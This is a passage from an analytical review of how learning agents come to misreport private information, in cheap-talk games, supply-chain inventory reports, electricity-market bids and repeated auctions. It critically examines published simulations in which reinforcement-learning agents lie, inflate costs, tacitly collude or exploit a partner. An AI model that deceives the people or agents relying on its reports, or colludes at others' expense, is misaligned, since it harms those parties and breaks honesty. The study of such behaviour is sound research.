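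which lies between the reported figure and the average. If ε is 10%, a report of 0.8 brings an order of 0.77. The factory holds 0.8 and wants 0.8, so it is 0.03 short. A report of 0.85 would bring 0.815, which is only 0.015 too high. The false report gets both firms closer to what they want. A factory holding 0.2 has the mirror-image reason to report 0.15, while a factory near the middle has no reason to exaggerate.

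If the factory keeps doing this, the benefit disappears. A report of 0.85 now comes from factories holding 0.8 as well as 0.85, so the retailer responds even more cautiously, and the incentive to exaggerate spreads. In the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, the sender ended up using the same message for several states near each end of the range. The permanent experiments, which occur one time in a thousand, are far too rare to cause this pooling on a grid with steps of 0.05. In the example above, ε has to exceed about 5% before any factory gains from overstating its stock by one step. The sender learns to pool the extreme states early in training, when the temperature is high and messages are close to random. It can get stuck there because the pooled code is still an equilibrium later on.

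The agents still achieve nearly all of the possible benefit from communication. Calvano and colleagues measure this benefit on a scale where babbling scores 0 and full revelation scores 1. They prove that any code the sender settles on must score above a lower limit, which is 0.98 for 21 states. At each end of the range, the worst such code uses one message for the four most extreme states, one for the next three, and one for the next two. In 1,000 runs that began with babbling, the scores ranged from 0.980 to 0.995. When the sender began with a perfectly truthful code, they ranged from 0.985 to 0.997, so the sender always became less truthful.

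Babbling, by contrast, is unstable when the agents share interests. Suppose the factory happens to send one message slightly more often than the others when its stock is 0.9. The retailer's answer to that message rises a little above 0.5. This earns the factory more when its stock is 0.9, so it sends the message more often at that level, and the answer rises again. When its stock is low, the factory learns to avoid the message.

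Lowering the temperature very slowly nearly always led the sender to full revelation in these simulations. When the sender is biased, however, slow cooling ends up hurting it, so a designer who is unsure whether interests conflict cannot pick a schedule that suits both cases. A sender with no conflict of interest can still overstate highs and understate lows, so exaggerated messages alone do not show that interests conflict. A sender with an upward bias has a reason to overstate both highs and lows.

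### Neural networks on a circle

Tables work only for small games. In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) trained small neural networks on a version of the problem where targets lie on a circle, so the range has no top or bottom. The sender's target is a random point, and the receiver's lies b degrees further round. The sender sees its own target and sends one symbol from a vocabulary of up to 256. The receiver sees only the symbol and picks a point. Each agent's loss is the angle between that point and its own target.

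The two agents have the same interests when b is 0°, and whatever one gains the other loses when b is 180°. If the symbols carry no information, each agent's expected loss is 90°. The sender is trained with REINFORCE rather than Q-learning. This method directly raises the probability of symbols that score better than usual and lowers the probability of those that score worse.

Noukhovitch and colleagues tested seven values of b, from 0° to 180°. For each value, they tried 100 combinations of training settings and reported the one with the lowest total loss, averaged over five runs. This loss rose with b, and they conclude that agents communicate in proportion to their shared interest. At 120°, information transfer was erratic and negligible, and at 180°, the messages were uninformative after some initial instability.

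Part of that rise is unavoidable, because the targets are b degrees apart and the two losses must add up to at least b however well the agents communicate. The total at b = 120° is a better indication that communication broke down. It could have been as low as 120° but was close to 180°, the total without communication. The results come from the best of 100 settings, so they show what such networks can learn but not what they usually learn.

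A low total loss can also hide an unequal outcome. Noukhovitch and colleagues repeated the experiment with a continuous number as the message instead of a symbol, and the total losses fell. But when b was 120° or 150°, the receiver hit its own target almost exactly and the sender's loss was close to b, which is worse than the 90° it would have had from silence. Despite its training, the sender gave away information that the receiver used against it. Following work on animal signals, they call this "manipulation" and reserve "communication" for cases in which both agents gain. They test for this by comparing each agent's loss separately with 90°, so a sender that misled its receiver into a loss above 90° would also fail the test.

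Noukhovitch and colleagues propose choosing between training settings by adding up the squares of the two agents' losses, where a lower sum is better. Suppose b is 120°. If the receiver loses nothing and the sender loses 120°, the squares add up to 14,400. If each loses 60°, the total loss is the same but the squares add up to only 7,200, so the measure favours an even split. But it cannot replace the comparison with silence. Without communication, each agent loses 90° and the squares add up to 16,200, so at this bias the measure would rank complete exploitation of the sender above no communication, even though the sender loses less in silence. Noukhovitch and colleagues call the measure a heuristic and recommend checking that both agents benefit.

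The sender's weakness came largely from how its network learned the mean and variance of the number it sent. Exploitation became much rarer when Noukhovitch and colleagues had the network learn the logarithm of the variance instead of the variance itself. Losses were also fairly even when the sender used symbols, although the receiver usually did better.

On the circle, a sender that reported its target truthfully would lose b, because a receiver that had learned the code would go straight to its own target. An even split would therefore leave the sender better off than truthful reporting, as would any loss smaller than b. But the networks generally never converged on one policy, and Noukhovitch and colleagues do not report how much the receiver could have gained from a best response. The sender's advantage might not survive a receiver that had fully adapted. It also can't be compared with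 a known equilibrium because, as Condorelli and Furlan point out, nobody has worked out the equilibria of the game on a circle.

### No record of past lies

The receivers in these three studies cannot punish the sender for a particular lie. Those in the studies by Condorelli and Furlan and by Noukhovitch and colleagues see only the current message. The receiver in the study by Calvano and colleagues knows the sender's whole policy, but it considers only the present round and does not try to influence what the sender learns. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a patient receiver could do so by punishing unwanted messages until the sender adopts the policy the receiver prefers, at least if the sender's updates give some weight to future rounds.

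## Inventory reports between a factory and a retailer

In a supply chain, the false message is often an order. Suppose a manufacturer can't meet demand and divides its supply among retailers in proportion to their orders. Only the retailer knows how much it needs, and it can get a bigger share by ordering more. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) proved in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* that retailers in this position order more than they would if supply were unlimited.

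In a small example, ten shops need 10 units each. The factory is equally likely to produce 80 units or more than enough, and the shops have to order before anyone knows which. Each missing unit costs a shop 3, and each surplus unit costs 1. If all ten order honestly, each is 2 units short half the time, for an expected cost of 3. If one shop orders 12.9 while the others stay honest, it gets its full 10 units in a shortage, and its expected cost falls to about 1.4.

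But the other shops can do the same. Orders stop rising only when each shop asks for 21.6 units. At that point, ordering one more unit brings only a third of a unit more in a shortage, which isn't worth the risk of a surplus. In a shortage, each shop still gets 8 units, the same as if they were all honest. When there is no shortage, each shop is left with 11.6 units it doesn't need. Its expected cost is 8.8, nearly three times what it would be if they were all honest.

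Unlike cheap talk, an inflated order carries a risk, since the manufacturer may fill it. If the shops were certain of a shortage, their orders could grow without limit. The manufacturer sees orders for 216 units when the shops need 100. Lee and colleagues warn that such orders carry little information and may even mislead. They report that General Motors divided scarce products among its dealers by past sales rather than by their orders, so that a dealer gained nothing by inflating an order.

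*Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* provides field evidence from a supplier with 73 stores, covering 3,251 products over 1,370 days. When supplies seemed likely to run short, the stores rushed to build up stock at the same time. This worsened the bullwhip effect, in which orders swing more than sales do and the swings grow at each step up the supply chain. The rush increased measures of the effect by 6% to 19%, so most of it had other causes. Lee and colleagues list three: retailers revise their forecasts after a good week, order in batches to save on costs, and stock up when the price is low. None of these involves a false claim, so erratic orders alone are not evidence of misreporting.

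### Stock announcements and sales forecasts

A shop that tells its customers "only two left" risks nothing, and the customers can't check. *Buying from the Babbling Retailer?* (Allon and Bassamboo, 2011) models such announcements as cheap talk. When all customers are alike, a single retailer's announcements carry no information in equilibrium. The same is true of the factory's reports in Crawford and Sobel's game when the factory wants the largest possible order whatever its stock.

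The retailer can sometimes have some influence over customers who differ in how much they would pay and how long they would wait, but not if those who would pay more would wait less. Allon and Bassamboo find that effective demand stays the same even when the retailer can influence each group of customers separately.

Forecasts pass in the other direction, from the buyer to its supplier. In the experiments in *Trust in Forecast Information Sharing* (Özer, Zheng and Chen, 2011), a manufacturer has a private forecast of demand and sends a figure to its supplier, which then decides how much capacity to build. In the version with high costs and high uncertainty, the forecast lies between 100 and 400, and actual demand differs from it by up to 75 either way. Capacity costs the supplier 60 per unit. The manufacturer buys at 75, sells at 100, and orders only once it knows the demand. It pays nothing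 for idle capacity, so it always wants the supplier to build more.

With these prices, both sides would gain from a truthful report that the supplier believed. The supplier would build 45 units fewer than the forecast, because idle capacity costs it far more than a missed sale. On average, the manufacturer would earn 5,050 per round and the supplier 2,850. Without any report, the supplier would build 159 units every time, and the manufacturer would earn about 3,750 and the supplier 1,720. If the manufacturer inflated every forecast by 100 and the supplier believed it, the manufacturer would earn about 6,220 and the supplier only 350. A supplier that expects inflated forecasts has no reason to act on them, so standard theory predicts babbling, in which the reports carry no information and the supplier ignores them.

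The participants communicated anyway. Leider, Keppler and colleagues (2023) repeated this version with 90 people at Michigan and Cornell in *Replication Report for "Trust in Forecast Information Sharing"*. Each participant met a new anonymous partner in each of 30 rounds. For each extra unit in the true forecast, reports rose by 0.75 units at Michigan and 0.72 at Cornell. For each extra unit in the report, suppliers built about 0.6 units more. In the first 30 rounds of the original experiment, the figures were 0.64 for reports and 0.66 for production.

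These reports were informative but inflated. In the line that Leider and colleagues fitted to the Cornell data, the average report was about 180 when the forecast was 100, and about 395 when it was 400. Manufacturers exaggerated low forecasts heavily and had little room to exaggerate high ones. Suppliers partly allowed for this by building about 229 units after a report of 300, rather than the 255 they would have built if they had taken it literally. Özer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of trust in which people care about more than money, which a program trained only on profit does not.

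*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tests language models as stand-ins for human participants in this game. The reports of one small model, LLaMA-3B, rose by only 0.27 units for each one-unit rise in the true forecast. It sent widely different reports for similar forecasts, and this noise explains much of the weak slope, so the slope is not a sign of strategic exaggeration. As the supplier, the model largely discounted the reports it received and built too little.

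### Two firms that learn separately

Wang and colleagues built their simulation to study what happens when both firms are learning programs. Using an earlier version, Wang, Wang and Sobey (2025) found in *Collaborating in a competitive world* that when demand was low, one program running both firms earned 2,385 per episode, while two separate programs earned a combined 224. The single program could see both warehouses and also charged a much higher price, which the researchers consider the main reason for the gap. The new simulation fixes the price and lets the factory send the retailer a stock figure.

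Each firm trains its own soft actor-critic agent, which consists of two neural networks, a critic and an actor. The critic estimates the long-run reward of each action, and the actor shifts towards actions with high estimates. A bonus for unpredictability keeps the actor exploring.

The factory buys each unit for 0.2 and sells it to the retailer for 6. The retailer also sells at 6, so it has no margin and can hardly avoid a loss. Storage costs each firm 0.2 per unit per day. Each missing unit costs the factory 70 and the retailer 140. The retailer can order up to 20 units a day. It can store 19 units, and the factory can store 59.

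Training lasts 60,000 simulated days, divided into episodes of 30 days. An episode ends early if a firm runs out of stock more than six times. Customers want about 10 units a day in the high-demand setting and about 2 in the low-demand one. Wang and colleagues ran each experiment ten times, under each of four regimes:

- Silence: the retailer always sees a zero in place of the factory's stock.
- Truth: the retailer sees the exact stock.
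- Lying: the retailer sees a random number between 0 and 59.
- Free choice: the factory picks one of these three options each day.

Wang and colleagues also used two kinds of reward. The own-profit reward includes only each agent's own revenue and costs. The collaborative reward adds a penalty of 10 per unit for the retailer and 20 for the factory when the other firm runs short. They removed these penalties before reporting the results to make the two sets of figures comparable. The table gives the average reward per episode, rounded to whole numbers.

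| Setting | Silence | Truth | Lying | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High demand, own profit** | | | | |
| Factory | 1,696 | 1,693 | 1,711 | 1,672 |
| Retailer | −373 | −376 | −376 | −361 |
| Total | 1,323 | 1,317 | 1,335 | 1,311 |
| **High demand, collaborative** | | | | |
| Factory | 1,653 | 1,636 | 1,719 | 1,651 |
| Retailer | −391 | −440 | −407 | −363 |
| Total | 1,262 | 1,195 | 1,312 | 1,288 |
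| **Low demand, own profit** | | | | |
| Factory | 43 | 72 | −6 | 46 |
| Retailer | −95 | −191 | −139 | −174 |
| Total | −52 | −119 | −145 | −128 |
| **Low demand, collaborative** | | | | |
| Factory | 5 | 110 | −10 | 34 |
| Retailer | 3 | −88 | −135 | −89 |
| Total | 8 | 22 | −145 | −55 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that lying is the most successful strategy when demand is high and that telling the truth is best when demand is low. The factory's average earnings fit this conclusion, since they are highest with lying in both high-demand settings and with truth-telling in both low-demand settings. However, these averages do not establish that deception has anything to do with the differences in earnings.

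### What the retailer could learn from the report

The factory's "lie" is a random number, so it is only noise, and the retailer has 60,000 days of training to learn to ignore it. Once it has, the factory should earn the same by lying as by reporting nothing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their lie is simple and suggest that a more strategic one might give the factory a better chance of a gain.

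When demand is high, even a truthful inventory report is of little use to the retailer. The retailer can order at most 20 units a day, so its order would be the same whether the factory held 28 units or 45. In the high-demand runs, the factory held between 28 and 35 units on average and never ran short.

Wang and colleagues argue that the retailer needs to know whether the factory has enough stock to fill its order. But in their printed equations, the retailer's stock always rises by the full amount it ordered, even if the factory didn't have that many units, and the shortage affects only the factory's reward. Under the own-profit reward, the factory's stock could then affect the retailer only by ending an episode early, so an ideal retailer would otherwise earn the same under all four regimes.

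With low demand and own-profit rewards, the simulated retailer did worse under truth than under silence, losing 191 rather than 95. It kept an average of 5.5 units in stock under truth, compared with 9 under silence, and ran out more often. If the program follows the printed equations, the retailer could have ignored the true figure at no cost. Either the extra input made its task harder to learn, or the runs differed by chance.

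The factory also has no obvious reason to exaggerate in this game. Suppose it holds 12 units, reports 40, and gets an order for 20. The order brings in 120, but the penalty for the 8 missing units is 560. A truthful report that led to an order for 12 would bring in 72 with no penalty. A factory with little stock would therefore prefer smaller orders, so it lacks the steady upward bias found in Crawford and Sobel's game. A factory with more than 20 units wants the largest order it can get, but it can safely tell the truth about its stock.

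### Whether a gain of 0.9% is more than chance

With high demand and own-profit rewards, the factory earns 15 more per episode by lying than by staying silent, a gain of 0.9%. It would earn the same amount by selling two or three extra units in a month when customers want about 300. Wang and colleagues report only averages over ten runs, with no measure of spread.

A difference of 15 between two averages of ten runs would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the standard deviation between runs were below about 16, which is less than 1% of the factory's reward. That threshold assumes a single comparison chosen in advance, but the table allows many, so the one that happens to favour lying needs stronger evidence.

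The earlier paper by Wang and colleagues gives some idea of how much results vary between runs, although its firms also set prices and sent no messages. Its graphs show the standard deviation over five runs as a shaded band. The paper describes the variation as "limited" when demand was high, though that could easily mean more than 1%, and as higher when demand was low, even after the agents had converged.

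Other differences in the new results give a rough scale for judging the supposed gain from lying. The retailer's average reward also varies by 15 across the four high-demand, own-profit regimes, although the reports should hardly matter to it. The factory kept about 28 units in stock under lying and silence but 34 under truth, and storing 6 more units for 30 days costs 36. A change in the factory's own stocking habits can thus change its reward by more than twice the supposed gain.

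Small differences early in a run can have large effects later. In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) had language models run four companies in a supply chain, then repeated some of the games with the same prompts, settings and customer demand. In one game, the variance of the top supplier's orders was 8 times that of customer demand on the first run and 134 times on the second. No request to the model had failed in either run, so the difference came from random sampling in the model. The games lasted only 12 periods, and Amar measured swings in orders, which are noisier than average profit. But even with three repetitions per setting, the estimated effect of a factory fire on one model's orders depended on which batch of runs was used.

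The gain is larger with the collaborative reward, where the factory earns 66 more (about 4%) by lying than by staying silent when demand is high. This gain would be distinguishable from chance if the standard deviation between runs were below about 70, which is more plausible. It still wouldn't be evidence that the retailer treated the false reports as true. The factory never ran short in these runs either, so the retailer had nothing useful to learn from the factory's stock. The reports may be jamming the retailer rather than persuading it of something false. A random input that changes every day may make it harder for the retailer to learn a good ordering policy, and the factory could profit from the retailer's mistakes.

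### Who gains from the truth

Wang and colleagues also report that when demand is low, truth improves the factory's reward by 158% and the retailer's by 7.5%. The factory's reward rises from 43 to 110, and the retailer's loss shrinks from 95 to 88. Both figures compare truth under the collaborative reward with silence under the own-profit reward, so the message and the reward function both change.

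When the reward is held fixed, however, switching from silence to truth helps the factory and hurts the retailer. Under the collaborative reward, the factory's result rises from 5 to 110 while the retailer's falls from 3 to −88, so the total rises by only 14. Under the own-profit reward, the factory gains 29 and the retailer loses 96, so silence gives the best total.

The retailer's small improvement comes from the change of reward. Under silence, the collaborative reward alone takes it from −95 to 3, and truthful reports then undo nearly all of this. (A later section takes up collaborative rewards as a remedy for misreporting.)

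When demand is low, the factory does better by telling the truth than by lying, by 78 under the own-profit reward and 119 under the collaborative one. Both gaps are larger than its gain from lying when demand is high. A gap of 78 would be distinguishable from chance if the standard deviation between runs were below about 83. Even then, it would be hard to explain a gap this large by the content of the reports, at least under the own-profit reward, where the retailer has almost no use for them.

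### What the factory does when it can choose

The factory can decide whether to misreport only in the free-choice regime, and even there it cannot choose which false figure to send. The table shows how often the factory chose each option.

| Setting | Truth | Silence | Lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| High demand, own profit | 19% | 40% | 41% |
| High demand, collaborative | 26% | 39% | 36% |
| Low demand, own profit | 29% | 31% | 40% |
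| Low demand, collaborative | 31% | 44% | 25% |

The factory never settled on the regime that earned it the most, which was always lying when demand was high and always telling the truth when demand was low. Under the own-profit reward, it lied about as often when demand was low as when it was high, even though lying was its worst regime when demand was low.

Wang and colleagues compare this mixture to the "madman strategy" in coercive bargaining, in which one side behaves irrationally to confuse the other. A simpler explanation is the soft actor-critic bonus for unpredictability. If the retailer mostly ignores the figure, all three options earn the factory about the same, and the bonus pushes it towards choosing each a third of the time. Most of the shares in the table are fairly close to that, although the 19% for truth and the 44% for silence are harder to explain this way.

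The factory may also have been unable to reach the best regime. In the truth regime, the retailer trains with a factory that never lies, so it can learn to rely on every figure. A factory that chooses what to report each day can't give the retailer that assurance. With high demand and own-profit rewards, only about a third of the figures it sent were true. The retailer can't tell which ones, and it can't punish lies because it keeps no record of past reports. One more truthful report would not earn the factory what the truth regime does, because the retailer would treat it like all the others. The factory faces the same problem as the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game, which would gain from committing to honesty but has no way to do so.

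Free choice also gave the retailer its best result in both high-demand settings, at −361 and −363. So even if the factory's mixture confused the retailer, the confusion did not harm the retailer in those settings. With low demand, the retailer did better under silence.

### Language models that run supply chains

*Making a Case for Research Collaboration Between Artificial Intelligence and Operations Research* (2025) stated that nobody yet understood the dynamics of self-interested learning agents in supply chains. Simulations from 2025 and 2026 that use language models mostly leave out misreporting.

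In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), language models play a version of the beer game, a classroom exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer each order from the next. The experimenter either tells each agent the true stock at every stage or tells it nothing about the others. The agents send no reports, so they have no chance to misreport. *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (2025) also varies how much information the agents share. It found that sharing dampened the bullwhip effect among risk-neutral and risk-averse agents, but that the benefit could shrink or reverse among risk-seeking ones. Like the first two columns for the simulated factory, this compares sharing information with sharing none.

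Amar's simulation comes closer because it gives the companies a public message board, where each can post up to 200 characters per period and nobody verifies the posts. Each company sees only its own stock, cash and orders, and its score depends on its own final cash and inventory. Amar tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. For each model, between 170 and 207 of 288 messages matched a keyword filter for sharing information, mostly about the company's own orders, stock and forecasts.

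Amar did not check whether these figures were true. The public logs contain every decision, so someone could compare each message with the company's stock at the time. These models did not train on the game's score, so a false figure could be an arithmetic error or a habit learned from human text, even if it had never earned the company anything.

The orders in these games were erratic, but rationing can't be the reason, because each supplier has only one customer. The models tended to run down their stock and then reorder in bulk. One GPT-6 Luna retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units over 12 periods, while customer demand stayed between 9 and 15. Some of the zeros in the first round of games came from failed requests to the model, which the software recorded as orders of zero. This happened in 22 of DeepSeek's 288 decisions. A supplier that treated such an order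 as evidence about demand would have been misled, although no agent had misreported anything.

### Generators that overstate their costs

Electricity markets provide a clearer case of learned misreporting. A power company knows what its plants cost to run and submits a price at which it is willing to sell. The market operator then chooses the cheapest combination of bids that meets demand. Because the operator treats bids as costs, a bid above cost is a misreport in the sense used here.

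*PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of power-grid simulations for reinforcement learning, compares learned bids with several fixed strategies on a small test grid. The generators are independent learners that use independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO), a method that directly adjusts each agent's probability of choosing an action. Their combined daily profits were:

| Bidding strategy | Profit per day |
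|---|---|
| True cost | £6,900 |
| Fixed medium markup | £303,000 |
| Learned (IPPO) | £395,000 |
| Highest markup allowed | £598,000 |

The learned bids earned about 57 times as much as truthful ones. The study gives 95% confidence intervals over five runs, and the four strategies ranked in the same order when demand rose by 10% or wind power fell by 5%. Here the generators themselves chose how far to depart from the truth. Withholding a bid is also unattractive, because a generator that does so sells nothing.

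The gain depends on a receiver that can't adapt. The market operator chooses bids by a fixed rule, so it can't learn to discount the generators' inflated bids. In the truthful baseline, every generator bids honestly, so the comparison measures what the generators gain by all inflating their bids together, not what one would gain by doing so while the others stayed honest.

The learned strategy was more selective than a uniform markup. When demand was above 800 megawatts, the market price was around £45 per megawatt-hour with learned bids, £50 with the medium markup and £75 with the highest. The learning generators earned more than those with the medium markup, even though the price during high demand was slightly lower, but a third less than they would have if all had bid the maximum. Either competition or incomplete learning could explain this shortfall, since a generator that bids too high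 may lose the sale to a cheaper rival.

Some simulations of this kind use learners that aren't fully independent. In *Learning Stability of Replay-Based Co-Optimization for Transmission Expansion under Strategic Bidding* (2026), each generator chooses its own bids, but a central network evaluates all the generators' actions during training. Real competitors wouldn't share such a network, and it may help the simulated generators find profitable combinations of bids that they wouldn't find alone.

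Real generators submit a schedule of prices for successive blocks of output, but most simulations reduce this to a single price or a single markup over cost. *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (2026) argues that this simplification weakens the conclusions one can draw about real markets. An agent that controls only a markup can learn how much to exaggerate its costs, but it can't learn to quote its first blocks honestly and inflate only the last ones, which are more likely to set the price.

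## Private valuations in repeated auctions

A generator misreports when it bids above its costs, and a collector misreports in the opposite direction when she bids less than a painting is worth to her. Whether the collector gains from underbidding depends on how the auction sets the price.

### What the payment rule rewards

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Garrido-Merchán shows case by case why an honest bid is best. If a painting is worth 10 to a collector and the highest rival bid is 7, a bid of 10 wins and leaves her 3 better off. Any other bid above 7 has the same result, because her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays. A bid below 7 loses her the painting. If the painting is worth only 5 to her, an honest bid loses, while a bid of 8 would win but leave her 2 worse off, because she would pay 7.

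In a first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid, so an honest bid earns nothing even when it wins. Bidders therefore bid less than their value, which economists call shading. Suppose an item is worth 0.8 to a bidder, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A bid of b wins with probability b, so the expected gain is

(0.8 − b) × b

The bidder's average gain is greatest when b is 0.4. The bidder then wins 40% of the time and gains 0.4 each time, for an average of 0.16. An honest bid of 0.8 would win twice as often but gain nothing.

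Shading still pays when everyone does it. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2023) give the standard result in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*. If N bidders have independent values, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the equilibrium bid is

(N − 1)/N × value

With two bidders, each bids half its value, and with ten, each bids nine-tenths. Against one rival that bids half its value, the bidder with a value of 0.8 again bids 0.4. The rival now never bids above 0.5, so the expected gain is 0.32, the same as in a second-price auction between honest bidders. The seller's average revenue is one-third in both formats, so shading in equilibrium doesn't reduce it.

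Economists who study mechanism design, the theory of how to write rules for auctions and similar institutions, treat a bid as a report of the bidder's value. In that sense a shaded bid is a misreport, and it passes all four parts of the test. The bidder controls it, it errs in a consistent direction, it earns more than bidding honestly or staying out of the auction, both of which earn zero, and the gain remains after rivals adapt.

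But shading doesn't deceive anyone who knows the rules. The seller takes a bid of 0.4 as an offer to pay 0.4, which it is. In the two-bidder equilibrium, the seller could work out the bidder's value by doubling the bid. The bidder would gain just as much from shading if the seller did this, whereas the factory gets its ideal order from an inflated stock figure only while the retailer believes the figure.

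*Bring Your Own Objective* (2026) proves that in a series of second-price auctions, bidding truthfully is the best strategy in every round if a bid has no effect on future prices. This condition fails if the seller uses past bids to set later prices, which gives buyers a reason to hide what they would pay (a later section covers this). It can also fail if the rival bidders are learning.

### What learning bidders do

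These questions matter in practice in online advertising, where exchanges sell each slot in milliseconds, so software does the bidding. From 2019, several large exchanges moved from second-price to first-price auctions. According to *Adaptive Bidding Policies for First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints under Non-stationarity* (2026), many bidders kept bidding their true values after the change and spent substantially more as a result.

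In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated pairs of Q-learning bidders in first-price and second-price auctions. The item was always worth 1 to each bidder, and they could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Each bidder kept one estimate per bid and had no record of earlier auctions. After a million auctions, the second-price bidders had settled on 0.95, while the first-price bidders had settled on bids that averaged 0.24 over 1,000 runs.

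Ordinary shading can't account for bids this low. When two bidders both value the item at 1, each gains by bidding one step above any low rival bid, so in a single auction the equilibrium bid is at or next to 0.95 in either format. If both bid 0.95 and a coin toss settles the tie, each earns 0.025 per auction on average, compared with 0.38 at the average price of 0.24. Both bidders gain at the seller's expense, which is why Banchio and Skrzypacz compare the outcome to tacit collusion. The low bids don't misreport private information, because the values never change and the agents have no private state to report.

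The bids stay low because agents that leave a low bid tend to drift back to it. Suppose both bid 0.30, so that each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average. One of them tries 0.35, wins every auction and earns 0.65, so it switches. The other now earns nothing and experiments until it also reaches 0.35. Each now earns 0.325 on average, less than when both bid 0.30. An agent updates only the estimate for the bid it just made, so the old estimates for 0.30 may still be high enough for both agents to return to that bid.

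In a second-price auction, the winner has no such reason to lower its bid, because it pays the rival's bid whether its own is 0.35 or 0.95. The loser can win only by bidding higher. When Banchio and Skrzypacz added an artificial push towards low bids, bids fell below equilibrium in the second-price auction as well, which supports this explanation. They also told first-price bidders the lowest bid that would have won, as Google began to do when it changed formats. The agents could then update all their estimates after every auction. For example, an agent that had just faced a rival bid of 0.35 could see that 0.30 would have lost. With this information, bids rose close to the competitive level.

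Later studies suggest that the collapse in bids depends heavily on how the agents learn. Bichler and colleagues reproduced it, then changed the settings. The original agents started with an estimate of 100 for every bid, more than they could earn, and had a discount factor of 0.99. When Bichler and colleagues started the estimates at zero and kept the rate of experimentation constant, the agents converged to the equilibrium. Lowering the discount factor to 0.25 also brought bids closer to it. A Q-learner paired with a bidder that used Exp3, a method that shifts probability towards bids that have earned high rewards, also reached the equilibrium, though more slowly than a pair of Exp3 bidders did.

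In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, Rawat (2023) varied ten features of simulated auctions at once over 1,024 runs. With every bidder's value fixed at 1, average revenue did not differ significantly between first-price auctions (0.819) and second-price auctions (0.813). Going from two bidders to four raised revenue by 21% of the overall average. The effect of the auction format depended on the discount factor. Rawat estimated that first-price auctions brought in about 0.04 less than second-price ones when the discount factor was 0.95, and about 0.05 more when it was zero.

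That fits the finding by Bichler and colleagues, but another of Rawat's results gives reason to doubt that updating every estimate at once helps. First-price revenue was about 0.035 lower when agents did this, averaged over the other settings.

*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) partly explains the difference between learning methods. It studies two sellers who compete on price and proves that prices become competitive if both use learners that almost never repeat an action that has nearly always done worse than some other action. Exp3 is such a learner, but Q-learning isn't, because it also counts future payoffs. A Q-learner that observes past prices can learn that undercutting its rival today leads to a price war tomorrow. But the bidders in Banchio and Skrzypacz's auction simulations observe no history, so they can't learn to foresee a rival's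 reaction, and their low bids need the other explanation.

In most of these experiments, bidders have no private values to misreport. Bichler and colleagues added them by drawing a new value for each of three bidders in every auction, from a grid between 0 and 1. Each bidder ran a separate Exp3 learner for each of its 21 possible values. After ten million auctions, the bidders had learned the equilibrium strategy, in which a bidder that values the item at 0.9 bids about 0.6. They learned to bid below their values from their own payoffs alone, without knowing how their rivals' values were distributed. Underbidding remained profitable even though their rivals were learning at the same time.

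In Rawat's version with private signals, the seller's revenue from Q-learners was 0.432 in first-price auctions and 0.486 in second-price auctions, although equilibrium revenue is the same in both. The signals were independent, but in some runs a bidder's value also depended on the others' signals. When bidders spread a fixed budget over many auctions, as much advertising software does, first-price auctions brought in more instead.

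A low bid may also reflect the goal someone gave the software. Advertising agencies often aim for the highest return on each dollar rather than the largest total profit. In the equilibrium that Bichler and colleagues derive for two such bidders and a minimum price of 0.05, a bidder with a value of 0.8 bids about 0.21, compared with 0.40 for a profit-maximiser. An investigator who assumed the bidders were maximising profit could mistake the low bids for collusion.

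A bidder's values can also depend on its past wins, since showing the same advert to the same person twice may achieve little. Patard, Pla and colleagues (2026) found in *DynamAuction* that bidding methods that plan ahead beat both standard reinforcement learning and a tuned shading rule in such auctions.

### Lying to one's own bidding agent

Before the auction begins, an advertiser who uses such software enters what a click or a sale is worth. The advertiser's agent treats this figure as the true value and bids accordingly. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that advertisers can gain by misreporting this value to their own agents, and that the usual advice about first-price and second-price auctions can be reversed.

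The agents are regret-minimising, so in the long run each does about as well as the best fixed bid would have done. The main example uses an algorithm called multiplicative weights. The agent starts by giving every possible bid an equal weight, and it chooses each bid with probability proportional to its weight. After each auction, it adjusts every weight according to what that bid would have earned. It never bids above the value its user reported.

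Two agents bid in a second-price auction, one for a user who reports a value of 1 and the other for a user who reports 0.5. At first both agents bid roughly at random up to their limits. The first agent loses some auctions when it bids below 0.5 but always wins when it bids above, so it soon stops making low bids. All its bids above 0.5 earn the same, because the price is the other agent's bid, and it ends up choosing evenly among them.

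From then on, the second agent loses every auction. Every bid it could make earns zero, so its weights stop changing and it never learns that bidding its full value of 0.5 is the best policy in a second-price auction. Its bids stay scattered between 0 and 0.5, skewed slightly towards the upper end because of the few auctions it won early on. The first user therefore pays about 0.27 on average, instead of the 0.5 they would pay if both agents bid honestly.

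Now suppose the first user's true value is 0.4. If she reports it honestly, the rival's agent outbids hers and she earns nothing. If she reports 1, the agents behave as before, and she wins every auction at an average price of about 0.27, for an average gain of about 0.13. The item goes to a user who values it at 0.4 instead of one who values it at 0.5, so the total value created falls.

This gain persists even though the rival's agent keeps learning. That agent has no regret, because no bid within its limit would have won. The rival's user, however, could respond with a larger report. The average price is always at least about half of the lower report, so if the rival reported 0.9, the price would be about 0.45 or more and the exaggeration would lose money. A user who exaggerates therefore risks losing money unless her value is more than about half of what the other user reports.

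The result also depends on the second agent no longer getting useful feedback, since an agent that sometimes wins keeps learning which bids are worth making. Kolumbus and Nisan contrast their result with earlier work by Feng and colleagues, in which all agents first bid at random for a long time and then learned to bid honestly. Kolumbus and Nisan also expect the seller to lose less when there are many advertisers whose values vary from auction to auction.

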